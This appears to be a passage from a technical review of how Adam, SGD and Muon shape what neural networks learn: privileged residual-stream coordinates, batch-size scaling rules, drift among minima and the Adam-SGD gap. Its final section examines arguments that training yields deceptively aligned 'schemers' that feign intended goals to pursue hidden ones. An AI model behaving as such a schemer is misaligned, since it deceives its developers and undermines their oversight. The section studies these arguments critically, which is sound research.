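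Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, examine the effect of rescaling without switching optimisers. They replace the square root in Adam's denominator with an adjustable power:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{(\hat v_t + \epsilon)^p}$$

This is close to momentum when $p = 0$ and to Adam when $p = 1/2$. In controlled experiments, the learning rate mostly affected how fast training progressed, while $p$ affected how updates were divided among coordinates, even at equal training loss. For an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a larger $p$ reduced the loss more on most examples but could increase it on the worst-fitted ones. It also changed which examples were fitted worst. Adam's higher worst-group scores in the previous experiments may therefore not extend to hard examples in general.

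### Special coordinates in transformers

Because Adam rescales each weight separately, it can also give individual coordinates inside a network a special role. Some coordinates, such as hidden ReLU neurons, are special under any optimiser because ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately. The residual stream of a transformer, the vector passed from layer to layer for each token, is different. Every layer applies one weight matrix to this vector to get its input, and another to its output before adding the result back.

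In large language models, a few coordinates of this vector have values up to 20 times as large as any other. Neither the architecture nor gradient flow gives a reason for coordinates to matter more than other directions. If we rotate the vector throughout the network and rotate the matrices to compensate, the network computes the same function (apart from a small effect of the usual normalisation layers), and gradient flow starting from the rotated weights follows the same path, rotated.

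Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) of Anthropic looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, they used kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. If features point in random directions, each token's values should look normally distributed, which gives a kurtosis of 3. Making one of 1,280 such values 20 times the typical size raises the kurtosis to about 74. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors.

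Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time. Replacing the normalisation layers with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the extreme values. Rounding errors could also favour the coordinate axes, so they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream was close to 3. The extreme values reappeared in the rotated coordinates used by the layers when all layers shared one rotation, but nearly vanished when each layer had its own. The team concluded that Adam was the most likely remaining cause, but did not test this by training a model with another optimiser.

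In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD and momentum, it stayed near zero even when they trained for about 16 times as many steps to match Adam's loss.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in larger GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam, 70 for RMSProp and about 3 for SGD. The SGD model also had the worst perplexity, so its low kurtosis could reflect incomplete training. They also introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before applying Adam's rescaling, so that the rescaling acts along different axes. OrthoAdam removed the extreme values without making the model worse, which is good evidence that the alignment between Adam's axes and the coordinates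 of the residual stream causes them. Other architectures may have causes besides Adam. *Residual Streams*, a blog post, points out that blocks in image models apply ReLU just before adding to the stream, which makes its coordinates special whatever the optimiser.

Extreme values make a model hard to compress. Storing numbers with few bits requires a scale that covers the largest value, which leaves little precision for the rest. In Kaul and colleagues' experiments, storing weights in 4 bits raised perplexity by 3,565, but by 0.3 when they trained the model with OrthoAdam and a modified attention mechanism.

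It is less clear whether the special coordinates carry meaning. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are artefacts, because the same coordinates take extreme values whatever the input. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features align with these coordinates, but leave open how Adam produces the alignment. Either way, the architecture's symmetry in this case correctly predicts the internal structure of models trained with SGD but not of those trained with Adam, even when their loss is equal.

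### Rotating Adam's axes

Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes also affects how fast it trains networks. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, measured this by rotating the gradients, letting AdamW compute its update in the rotated coordinates and then rotating the update back. They prove that the same procedure would leave SGD's path unchanged. With AdamW, a random rotation of all the weights together slowed training by 16% for a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters and by 96% for a small vision transformer. It made little difference to a 50-layer residual network, a type of model on which SGD has traditionally been competitive with Adam.

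The effect depended on which weights the rotation mixed. Mixing only the weights that feed into the same neuron did no harm and slightly helped GPT-2. Mixing weights within a layer did some harm, and mixing weights across layers did the most harm. This may explain why the rotated models in Elhage et al. and Kaul et al. trained as well as ordinary ones. Rotating the residual stream mixes weights only within each matrix, so Adam can still take different step sizes in different parts of the network.

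Randomly rotating all the weights made Adam's averages of squared gradients more alike across coordinates, so its step sizes varied less, which would make it behave more like SGD with momentum. Some axes work better than the ordinary ones, however. Maes and colleagues periodically computed the singular directions of each layer's gradient matrix, used those as Adam's axes, and found that GPT-2 trained faster than with no rotation.

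The existing assumptions tested from the theory of Adam do not fully account for these results. One common assumption limits the largest entry of the gradient. In a trained GPT-2 model, a random rotation reduced that entry from 0.883 to 0.015, which should have helped Adam, but training became slower. Another measure, the sum of the absolute entries of the Hessian, correctly predicted the harm from rotating all the parameters and the benefit from using singular directions, but wrongly predicted harm from mixing the weights that feed into one neuron.

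Muon should be less likely to create special coordinates in the residual stream, because it does not favour the coordinate axes within a matrix. Such coordinates could remain in models whose token embeddings are still trained with AdamW, since the embeddings write directly to the stream.

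## Gradient noise, batch size and the gap between Adam and SGD

Much of the theory so far assumes exact gradients, but practical training uses random batches. Because sampling noise affects how fast each coordinate moves under Adam but not under SGD, the two optimisers respond differently to a change in batch size. Over long runs, noise can also lead them to different solutions.

### Adding noise to the flow

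A batch gradient is the full gradient plus a random error. If one example's error has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average over a batch of $B$ independent examples has covariance $\Sigma/B$. An SGD step therefore moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L$ plus a random amount whose standard deviation is proportional to $\eta/\sqrt B$. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) reproduces both parts in continuous time:

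$$dw = -\nabla L(w)\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;\Sigma(w)^{1/2}\,dZ_t$$

Here $Z_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any interval is normally distributed with variance equal to the interval's length. One SGD step takes time $\eta$, so the change in $Z_t$ over a step has standard deviation $\sqrt\eta$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{\eta/B}$ gives $\eta/\sqrt B$, as required.

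The learning rate and batch size appear in this equation only as the ratio $\eta/B$, so multiplying both by four leaves the equation unchanged. This is the linear scaling rule for SGD. With the larger batches, SGD takes a quarter as many steps over the same data, but each step is four times as long.

An SDE predicts the distribution of outcomes over many runs, including the expected loss, but not the weights that a particular run will reach.

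### The square-root rule for Adam

In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) proved that SDEs can also approximate RMSProp and Adam, and found a different scaling rule. In their simplest example, the gradient is a constant $\bar g$ plus noise with a much larger standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of squared gradients is then about $\sigma^2$, so RMSProp's step is roughly $-\eta g_t/\sigma$. After $k$ steps, the weight has moved by $-k\eta\bar g/\sigma$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\eta\sqrt k$.

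Suppose $\bar g = 0.01$, $\sigma = 1$, and RMSProp takes 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. A batch four times as large halves the noise and leaves 2,500 steps for the same data:

| | Noise | Learning rate | Steps | Average movement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original batch | 1 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fourfold batch, same rate | 0.5 | 0.001 | 2,500 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
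| Fourfold batch, doubled rate | 0.5 | 0.002 | 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fourfold batch, quadrupled rate | 0.5 | 0.004 | 2,500 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the batch size quadruples, RMSProp's learning rate must double to preserve both the average movement and the spread. SGD needs a fourfold increase, but RMSProp divides by half as much noise, which already doubles its average step. In general, RMSProp's learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

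The full rule also changes Adam's other settings. When the batch grows by a factor of $\kappa$, the rule multiplies the learning rate by $\sqrt\kappa$, $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ by $\kappa$, and $\epsilon$ by $1/\sqrt\kappa$. For a fourfold batch, $\beta_1$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, $\beta_2$ falls from 0.999 to 0.996, and $\epsilon$ halves. The momentum average then covers about 2.5 batches instead of ten, which is the same number of examples. The formula assumes that both $\beta$s are close to one. Starting from $\beta_1 = 0.9$, it gives a negative $\beta_1$ for any batch more than ten times as large.

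The SDE for RMSProp shows more clearly what happens to the preconditioner. It measures time so that each step takes up $\eta^2$, not $\eta$, and tracks $u$, the average of squared gradients divided by the noise variance $\sigma^2$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise when $\sigma = 1$, the equations are

$$dw = -P^{-1}\left(\nabla L(w)\,dt + \sigma_0\,\Sigma(w)^{1/2}\,dZ_t\right), \qquad du = c_2\left(\operatorname{diag}\Sigma(w) - u\right)dt$$

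where $P$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $\sigma_0\sqrt{u_i} + \epsilon_0$. The constants are $\sigma_0 = \eta\sigma$, $\epsilon_0 = \eta\epsilon$ and $c_2 = (1-\beta_2)/\eta^2$. For Adam, momentum smooths the gradient and its noise before the division. Once the bias corrections have faded, the weights and the momentum average follow

$$dw = -P^{-1}m\,dt, \qquad dm = c_1\left(\nabla L(w) - m\right)dt + \sigma_0\,c_1\,\Sigma(w)^{1/2}\,dZ_t$$

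with $c_1 = (1-\beta_1)/\eta^2$ and the same equation for $u$. The square-root rule holds all of these constants fixed when the batch size changes.

The equation for $u$ no longer contains the squared gradient, so $u$ tracks only the variance of the noise. In full-batch training, the denominator tracks only the gradient, and Adam resembles sign descent. When noise dominates, Adam divides each coordinate's gradient by the size of the noise in that coordinate. If the noise stayed constant, the average motion would be gradient flow with a fixed multiplier for each coordinate. In a real network, the noise changes with the weights, so the multipliers change too.

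*Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) places the square-root rule at one end of a family of scaling rules. The rule at the other end keeps the squared gradient in the equation for the preconditioner. Adam therefore has several continuous limits, even among those that include noise.

### When the equations and the rule fail

The approximation theorem requires a smooth loss, small steps and noise much larger than the gradient. Malladi and colleagues show that no SDE can approximate RMSProp in their simple example when the noise is much smaller than the gradient. The theorem also excludes heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are too common for Brownian motion to describe. They consider it an open question whether real gradient noise is heavy-tailed.

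One test of whether finite steps matter simulated smaller steps by combining two batch gradients with weights that sum to one, such as $-0.82$ and $1.82$. This preserves the average gradient but doubles the standard deviation of the noise. Adjusting the other settings by the square-root rule then halves the learning rate without changing the SDE, so four small steps replace one ordinary step. The test amplified the noise by up to eight times while training a residual network on CIFAR-10 with Adam. The accuracy, gradient size and noise level all stayed close to those of ordinary Adam, so the finite steps apparently mattered little in this noisy setting. This result does not carry over to full-batch training, where oscillation makes central flows necessary.

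The rule itself also did reasonably well in their experiments. Raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 on CIFAR-10 changed test accuracy by at most 3%. In larger experiments, results with small and large batches differed by at most 1.5% in accuracy for images and 0.5 in perplexity for language.

Later results are less favourable. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tested hundreds of scaling rules for networks trained with Muon on most weight matrices and AdamW on the remaining weights. On an image task, the best rule increased both learning rates with the square root of the batch size. On a language task, the best overall rule left both learning rates unchanged and increased Muon's weight decay in proportion to the batch size, although square-root scaling worked best for moderately larger batches. The best rules for both tasks kept $\beta_1$ fixed,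 whereas the SDE's scaling rule changes it with batch size.

A calculation for sign descent shows why the exponent can change. Suppose a coordinate's gradient has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. Its sign is correct about 54% of the time, so the weight advances by about 0.08 times the learning rate per step on average. Quadrupling the batch size halves the standard deviation to 0.5 and raises the average advance to about 0.16 times the learning rate. The learning rate must then double to cover the same distance in a quarter as many steps. If the mean is 3 instead, the sign is almost always correct at either batch size, so the learning rate must quadruple.

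A network contains directions of both kinds, so no single exponent is right for all of them. Dang and colleagues tested this by making the batch 16 times as large partway through a language-model run and raising the learning rate by the square-root rule, which increased the loss. Keeping small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed between 35% and 59.5% of that increase for most starting points, measured over a short further stretch of training. Keeping them in 768 random directions instead changed the increase by at most 3%. The effect disappeared near the end of training, after the learning rate had decayed. These tests used Muon, so they support the explanation but are weaker evidence of how large the problem is for Adam.

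### Drift among solutions of equal loss

Gradient flow stops once it reaches a minimum, but individual batches can still have nonzero gradients there, so SGD keeps moving unless every example's gradient is zero. If many connected weight settings fit the data equally well, this noise can move the weights slowly from one to another.

The cause is the same third-order term in the gradient, $\tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S$, that lowers the sharpness at the edge of stability. Here $S$ is the curvature across a valley whose floor consists of solutions with equal loss, and $x$ is the distance from the floor. In this case the steps are stable, but noise keeps moving the weights off the floor, so the term still pushes them toward flatter parts of the valley.

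For SGD with gradient noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ across the valley, the variance of $x$ settles near $\eta\sigma^2/(2S)$. The average movement along the floor in one step is then

$$-\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{4S}\,\nabla S$$

Because this is proportional to $\eta^2$, the weights take on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps to move far along the floor, or about 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The usual SDE is guaranteed to approximate SGD for only about $1/\eta$ steps, so theorists model the drift with a separate equation called a slow SDE.

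The drift simplifies under label noise, which means adding fresh random errors to the training labels at every step. For a network that fits the clean labels perfectly, the covariance of the gradient noise is then proportional to the Hessian, so $\sigma^2 = \alpha S$ for some constant $\alpha$. The drift becomes $-\tfrac14\alpha\eta^2\nabla S$, which is gradient descent on the curvature $S$. When there are many directions across the valley, SGD lowers the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries.

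Adam divides its steps across the valley by about $\sigma$, so its effective learning rate there is $\eta/\sigma$. Putting this into the formula for the variance of $x$ gives $\eta\sigma/(2S)$. Under label noise, the average pull along the floor is

$$\frac{\eta\sqrt\alpha}{4\sqrt S}\,\nabla S = \frac{\eta\sqrt\alpha}{2}\,\nabla\sqrt S$$

Adam therefore lowers the square root of the curvature. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, prove the general result with a slow SDE. Under label noise and with $\epsilon = 0$, their equation for Adam can come to rest only where small moves along the set of solutions leave the following measure unchanged to first order:

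$$\sum_i \sqrt{H_{ii}} \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \sum_i H_{ii} \ \text{ for SGD}$$

Here $H_{ii}$ are the diagonal entries of the Hessian. Suppose one solution has a diagonal Hessian with entries 9 and 0, and another has entries 4 and 4. SGD's measure is 9 for the first and 8 for the second, so it favours the second. Adam's measure is 3 for the first and 4 for the second, so it favours the first. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the first solution's diagonal entries to 4.5 and 4.5 but leaves the second's at 4 and 4. SGD's measures do not change, but Adam's become 4.24 and 4, so Adam now favours the second. Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes thus affects which solution noise favours, as well as the path and speed of training.

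Li and colleagues tested the theory on a linear model with 10,000 inputs, of which only 50 mattered. They wrote each coefficient as a difference of two squares, $u_i^2 - v_i^2$. At the solutions each measure favours, one of the two squares is zero and the curvature is four times the size of the coefficient. SGD therefore lowers the sum of the coefficients' sizes, while Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of those sizes, which favours fewer nonzero coefficients. As they added training examples, Adam's test loss dropped sharply to near zero at about 420, while SGD's fell more gradually.

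Adam did worse than SGD on a second task, recovering a low-rank matrix as the product of several weight matrices. Its solution had a higher Hessian trace than SGD's but a lower value of the square-root measure, as predicted. The two methods had similar training error, but Adam had higher test error, probably because the square-root measure does not favour low rank.

Li and colleagues find that momentum does not change this bias, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result for SGD. Li and colleagues' result is also compatible with Cattaneo and colleagues' finding that full-batch Adam typically hinders the reduction of the gradient's one-norm, because that correction comes from finite steps without noise, while this drift comes from noise over a much longer stretch of training.

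The theorem covers training without weight decay from a point near a smooth set of minima, and it assumes that $1-\beta_2$ is proportional to $\eta^2$ as the learning rate $\eta$ shrinks. At Adam's default settings, $1-\beta_2$ is 0.001 and $\eta^2$ is 0.000001, so it is unclear how well the limit describes ordinary runs. Like the margin theorems, it is more relevant to small datasets that a network can fit completely than to language models.

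### Noise and rare words as explanations of the gap

Adam's large advantage over SGD on language models needs a separate explanation, because it appears in the training loss long before any drift among minima. In 2020, Jingzhao Zhang and others observed that Adam outperformed SGD on transformers when the gradient noise was heavy-tailed. Adam divides its updates by a running estimate of gradient size, which limits the effect of an unusually large gradient, so robustness to such noise was a plausible cause of its advantage.

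Kunstner and others tested this explanation in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) by training with full batches, which removes sampling noise. The gap between Adam and SGD stayed as large or grew, and Adam gained more than SGD from the reduction in noise. Sign descent, which ignores the size of gradients, did badly with small batches but closed most of the gap with full ones. Robustness to noise is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, and the results point to the equal treatment of large and small gradients.

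Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) then proposed, in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, that Adam has an advantage on language because a few words are very common and a great many are rare. Examples in which a word is the correct answer contribute to the average gradient in proportion to that word's frequency, so gradient descent learns rare words slowly. Adam's division removes much of this difference. In their experiments, the loss fell more slowly on rare words than on common ones under gradient descent, while Adam and sign descent were less affected. They reproduced the pattern in image classifiers and linear models by making some classes much rarer than others. They also proved for a linear model that gradient flow converges slowly on rare classes and that continuous-time sign descent does not.

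Here, gradient-flow theory correctly predicts SGD's weakness but would be misleading if applied to Adam. This case does not show that rare words are the only reason for the gap between Adam and SGD, or that every dataset with rare classes will produce one.

### The gap across data, architectures and batch sizes

In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) compared Adam and SGD on text, photographs, human DNA and molecules, training a transformer and another kind of network on each. In the main comparisons, they clipped unusually large gradients and used the same learning-rate schedule for both optimisers, with no weight decay. They tuned the learning rate and momentum at each batch size, usually setting $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ for Adam so that both methods had two settings to tune. They compared final training loss after a fixed number of examples,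 so a larger batch meant fewer steps.

| Network and data | Batch size | Lower loss | Difference, relative to Adam's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, web text | 1,024 | Adam | About 8% |
| Gated convolutional network, web text | 1,024 | Adam | About 10% |
| Transformer, DNA with a five-letter vocabulary | 256 | Adam | About 11% |
| Graph transformer, molecules | 1,024 | Adam | About 20% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-21K photographs | 256 | SGD | About 12% |
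| Residual network, ImageNet-21K photographs | 1,024 | SGD | About 13% |

The two text models had about 50 million parameters each and trained on one billion tokens. The transformer's final loss was 3.683 with Adam and 3.995 with SGD, which correspond to perplexities of about 40 and 54. The convolutional model also shows the gap despite having no attention layers, so attention cannot be necessary for it.

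The DNA result is evidence that Adam can outperform SGD without rare words. The vocabulary consisted of the four nucleotides and a letter for unsequenced positions, and the nucleotides were almost equally common. Adam still outperformed SGD, even with a batch size of one. The molecule task required the network to predict a number, so it had no classes. On ImageNet-21K, some classes are far more common than others, yet SGD did better in both comparisons in the table.

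Zhang and colleagues also repeated one of the image experiments in which Kunstner and colleagues had made some classes artificially rare. They reproduced the original gap of 0.183 in training loss between Adam and SGD. When they modernised the vision transformer and added gradient clipping, the gap fell to 0.012. Class imbalance can still slow SGD, but how much evidently depends on the network and training recipe.

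For the text transformer, they trained some layers with Adam and the rest with SGD. Using Adam only for the output layer, which has a separate set of weights for each token, removed 69% of the gap. Using it only for the token embeddings removed 33%. Using it for the output layer, embeddings and normalisation layers together left a difference of about 1% in loss. This fits the rare-word explanation for text, since a token's frequency directly affects the gradients in the output layer and embeddings, though other differences between layers could also contribute.

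Architecture had a similarly large effect on ImageNet-21K. Starting with a residual network, Zhang and colleagues added features of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, one at a time:

| Network | Adam's loss | SGD's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original residual network | 6.133 | 5.337 |
| With layer normalisation | 7.725 | 7.162 |
| Also with GeLU activations | 6.275 | 6.306 |
| Also with depthwise convolutions | 6.071 | 6.791 |
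| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 |

Adding any one of the three features to the original network left SGD clearly ahead. Adam outperformed SGD only when the features were combined, so it is hard to attribute the gap to any one of them.

In most settings, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on the data and architecture, and was much larger for photographs than for text. The crossover also appeared in a language model with 250 million parameters and in validation loss, so it was not limited to the smallest models or to the training data.

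A likely reason is that Adam's average step grows as noise falls, while SGD's does not. With a fixed number of examples, larger batches mean fewer steps, and Adam can partly make up for this by taking longer ones. SGD needs a higher learning rate to do the same, but training becomes unstable if the rate is too high. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from an analysis of a noisy quadratic loss, where early progress under SGD depended on the number of steps, while sign descent benefited from larger batches.

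There are exceptions. Adam was already ahead at the smallest batch size on DNA, and SGD remained ahead at a batch size of 65,536 for a residual network trained on photographs. Setting $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ also hurt Adam at small batch sizes. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the two separately on text, Adam performed about as well as SGD, using $\beta_2 = 0.999$ at a batch size of 16 and $\beta_2 = 0.9999$ at a batch size of one. They explain this by saying that Adam approaches SGD as $\beta_2$ approaches one. Adam's denominator does become nearly constant over time, but it can still differ between coordinates, so equal performance need not mean that Adam has become SGD.

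They also offer a theoretical model based on worst-case convergence bounds for normalised SGD and sign descent with momentum. The outcome depends on a ratio $r$ of two measures of smoothness. For a quadratic with a diagonal Hessian, $r$ is the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one. In $d$ dimensions, the model predicts that SGD does better at every batch size if $r$ exceeds $d^{1/3}$. Otherwise, it predicts either a crossover as batch size changes or an advantage for sign descent at every batch size. In 1,000 dimensions, the threshold is $r = 10$, so sign descent can have an advantage only if most of the curvature lies in a few directions.

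The model is weak evidence for the cause of the crossover. It compares upper bounds instead of actual losses, and the bounds use different gradient norms for the two methods. Since the model allows all three outcomes, a fair test would measure $r$ in a network and predict the result before training. Zhang and colleagues instead matched their networks to the model's cases after seeing which optimiser won.

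Crossovers also occur between other optimizers. After separate tuning at each batch size, Dang and colleagues found that SOAP, which applies Adam in axes derived from the gradient matrices, gave the best language models with batches of up to a million tokens, while Shampoo did best at two million. They also prove that SGD can beat Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, when batches are small and lose to it when they are large. Newton's method speeds up progress in flat directions but amplifies the gradient noise there, and larger batches reduce that noise.

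### What equal loss leaves open

The gap can also disappear with more training. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer for 80 passes over ten million tokens of simple stories, starting with Adam and then continuing with either optimiser. Both optimisers brought the training loss close to zero, though SGD took longer. In a single pass over one billion tokens of web text, SGD did not catch up with Adam.

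Two networks can reach equal loss but use different features or behave differently, as in Li and colleagues' matrix task and Vasudeva and colleagues' Boolean task. SGD theory therefore may not describe Adam even at a batch size where the two optimisers perform equally well. Such a batch size would still be useful for comparing what the networks have learned, because a difference in features could not simply reflect one optimiser having fitted the data better.

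## Arguments about learned goals that speak of SGD

Networks with the same loss can rely on different features, and they might also have different goals. A learned goal is whatever a trained system acts to bring about, which may differ from what its training rewarded. Some influential arguments about learned goals rely on claims about which solutions SGD tends to find, although developers would most likely train the systems these arguments describe with Adam or Muon.

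Most of these arguments concern deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system has a goal its developers did not intend, and it performs well in training because it expects this to help it pursue that goal later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls such a system a schemer if it seeks power for itself or other AIs. He gives a gut estimate of about 25% for the probability that a system is a schemer if it is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals, understands that it is in training and was trained with the standard methods of 2023.

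A schemer and a well-intentioned system can behave identically in training and so have the same loss. Which one training produces is then a question of implicit bias, like the earlier question of which classifier an optimiser reaches when many fit the data.

### The path to a deceptive goal

Xu (2020) argued that SGD favours deceptive alignment, and Hubinger (2022) developed the case in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Both compare three kinds of system that could perform perfectly in training. An internally aligned system has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned system instead has a pointer to that goal, so it uses its knowledge of the world to work out what the developers want and pursues that. A deceptively aligned system has some other long-term goal and pretends to share the intended one.

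Hubinger makes separate arguments for high and low path dependence, the degree to which the final model depends on the order of events in training. If path dependence is high, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Early in training, a network acquires proxies, rough goals that correlate with the intended one. For example, a system trained to collect a coin in a video game might learn to head for the right edge of the screen, because the coin is always there.
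2. Gradient descent follows the steepest path, so it favours the changes that improve performance fastest.
3. Improving a proxy has diminishing returns. In Xu's version, if a proxy already agrees with the intended goal in 99% of cases, the benefit of improving it further is 99% smaller.
4. The network meanwhile keeps learning about the world, including how training works. It will probably understand the training process before its proxies are perfect.
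5. Its knowledge of what the developers want is then better than its proxies. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal closes this gap at once, because a system that wants coins forever has a reason to do whatever training rewards now.
6. An accurate pointer would close the gap too, but takes many more steps to build. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a pointer to its mother, and it is a poor one.
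7. Gradient descent therefore makes the system deceptive. From then on, the content of its long-term goal no longer affects performance, so the goal crystallises, except for what Hubinger calls "regularization updates".

Xu used a toy model to illustrate which of these developments comes first. In the model, the network becomes deceptive at step 125, long before it has an accurate pointer. The model's growth rates are assumptions, so the result is not evidence about real training.

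In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk questioned whether the gap would ever appear. He suggested that a network's concept of what its developers want would probably improve because the network was already using it as a target, in which case its goals would improve along with its knowledge. He also pointed out that a long-term goal is useful only to a network that can plan far ahead, so a pointer might be easier to learn earlier in training.

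Carlsmith considers a similar argument, in which SGD changes the system's goal to the nearest one that earns maximum reward. He objects that SGD has to reach a new goal through tiny changes, each of which raises reward, and that it is unclear why caring about gold coins slightly further into the future would earn slightly more reward now. He also objects that the intended goal may be just as close to the system's current one. A system that seeks round gold objects might be about as near to seeking gold coins as it is to seeking round gold objects forever. Carlsmith does not treat the first objection as decisive, because the same intuition would suggest that eyes could not evolve.

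He also describes a path that requires less of SGD. Training might produce a long-term goal for unrelated reasons, and the system might later realise that performing well would serve that goal.

### Counting goals and simple goals

If path dependence is low, all training runs converge on roughly the same solution, which Hubinger expects to be the simplest one. He divides a system into a model of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. He argues that all three kinds of system need about the same world model and planning procedure, but differ in how much it takes to specify the goal. An internally aligned system has to contain the whole intended goal, however complicated, whereas a deceptive one can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. Deceptive systems are slower, since they must work out that behaving as intended during training serves their goal. Hubinger doubts that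 a preference for speed would do much to prevent deception, because in some experiments the smallest networks that fit their training data did worst on new data.

Carlsmith thinks the advantage of simple goals may be tiny. If 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even a schemer needs those concepts to understand what training rewards, so it saves only the parameters needed to connect one of them to its motives.

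Carlsmith gives more weight to a counting argument. A great many long-term goals would motivate scheming, while only a few specific goals lead to equally good performance without it. In the strict version, this means that SGD will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a version he calls hazy, in which the number of ways to end up with a schemer is a reason to take the possibility seriously until something rules it out. He is cautious because SGD may favor one kind of system, just as Bob may favor Mexican food, in which case a count showing ten times as many Chinese restaurants in his area is a poor guide to where he will eat.

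Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that this reasoning would also predict that large networks overfit, since far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new inputs than succeed. Large networks usually generalise well, so they conclude that counting the possibilities is a bad way to predict what training finds.

Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that counting functions or goals one by one goes wrong because it ignores that some correspond to far more weight settings than others. Counting the weight settings behind each goal might be informative, but nobody knows how to do it. The criticism of counting does not affect the path arguments, since they do not depend on the total number of deceptive goals.

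### Reward as a cause of weight changes

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the common assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning will come to want reward. He argues that reward matters because of how it changes the network. For example, rewarding a system for picking up trash strengthens the computations it uses to recognise trash, seek it out and put it away, but the system may never form the goal of receiving reward.

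The simplest policy-gradient method shows what he means. If the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then receives reward $R$, the weights change by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, R\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the system gave to that action. The reward scales a change that makes the action more likely. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent $R$ or care about it.

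Turner's point holds for any optimiser that turns rewards into weight changes, but how a reward's size matters depends on the optimiser. Adam's steps do not depend on the overall scale of the gradients, so a reward's effect depends on its size relative to other rewards in the same run.

### What the arguments require of the optimiser

In these arguments, "SGD" appears to mean gradient-based training in general. Hubinger uses "SGD" and "gradient descent" interchangeably. His evidence includes work by Mingard and colleagues, which tested several optimisers, and grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after fitting its training data. The original grokking experiments mostly used AdamW. Carlsmith has in mind pretraining on large amounts of data followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and he counts any signal used to compute gradients as reward. Turner writes about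 deep reinforcement learning, and Belrose and Pope's point about overfitting applies whatever the optimiser.

Some of these arguments use narrower wording. Xu describes each training step as the infinitesimal change that improves performance most, which describes gradient flow. Carlsmith uses the "easiest" change for SGD to mean, roughly, the direction of the steepest gradient. Adam does not generally move the weights in that direction.

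Four premises about the optimiser do most of the work:

| Premise | Arguments that use it |
|---|---|
| Training favours small changes that lower the loss | Xu; Hubinger on high path dependence; Carlsmith on the nearest goal; Turner |
| Training favours simple solutions | Hubinger on low path dependence; the simplicity argument that Carlsmith examines |
| Proxies, knowledge and long-term goals arrive in a particular order | Xu; Hubinger on high path dependence; Carlsmith on both paths to scheming |
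| Parts of a network that barely affect the loss barely change | Hubinger on crystallised goals |

The authors do not work out whether these premises hold for Adam, and the calculations that follow are not theirs.

### Small changes that lower the loss

Let $g$ be the full gradient and $P$ a diagonal matrix of positive factors, such as Adam's preconditioner. Without momentum, a step of $-\eta P g$ changes the loss by

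$$L(w - \eta P g) - L(w) = -\eta\, g \cdot P g + O(\eta^2), \qquad g \cdot P g = \sum_i P_{ii}\, g_i^2$$

The sum is positive unless the gradient is zero, so a small enough step lowers the loss. A small enough step of Muon without momentum also lowers the loss, by about $\eta$ times the sum of the gradient matrix's singular values. Carlsmith's objection about jumps therefore applies to these optimisers as well. In the limit of small steps, none of them can follow a route along which the loss must first rise.

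Momentum can briefly move a weight in a direction that raises the loss. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, then changes to $-0.5$ and stays there. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the new gradient average is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.85$, so the weight keeps moving in the old direction. The average changes sign after about ten steps.

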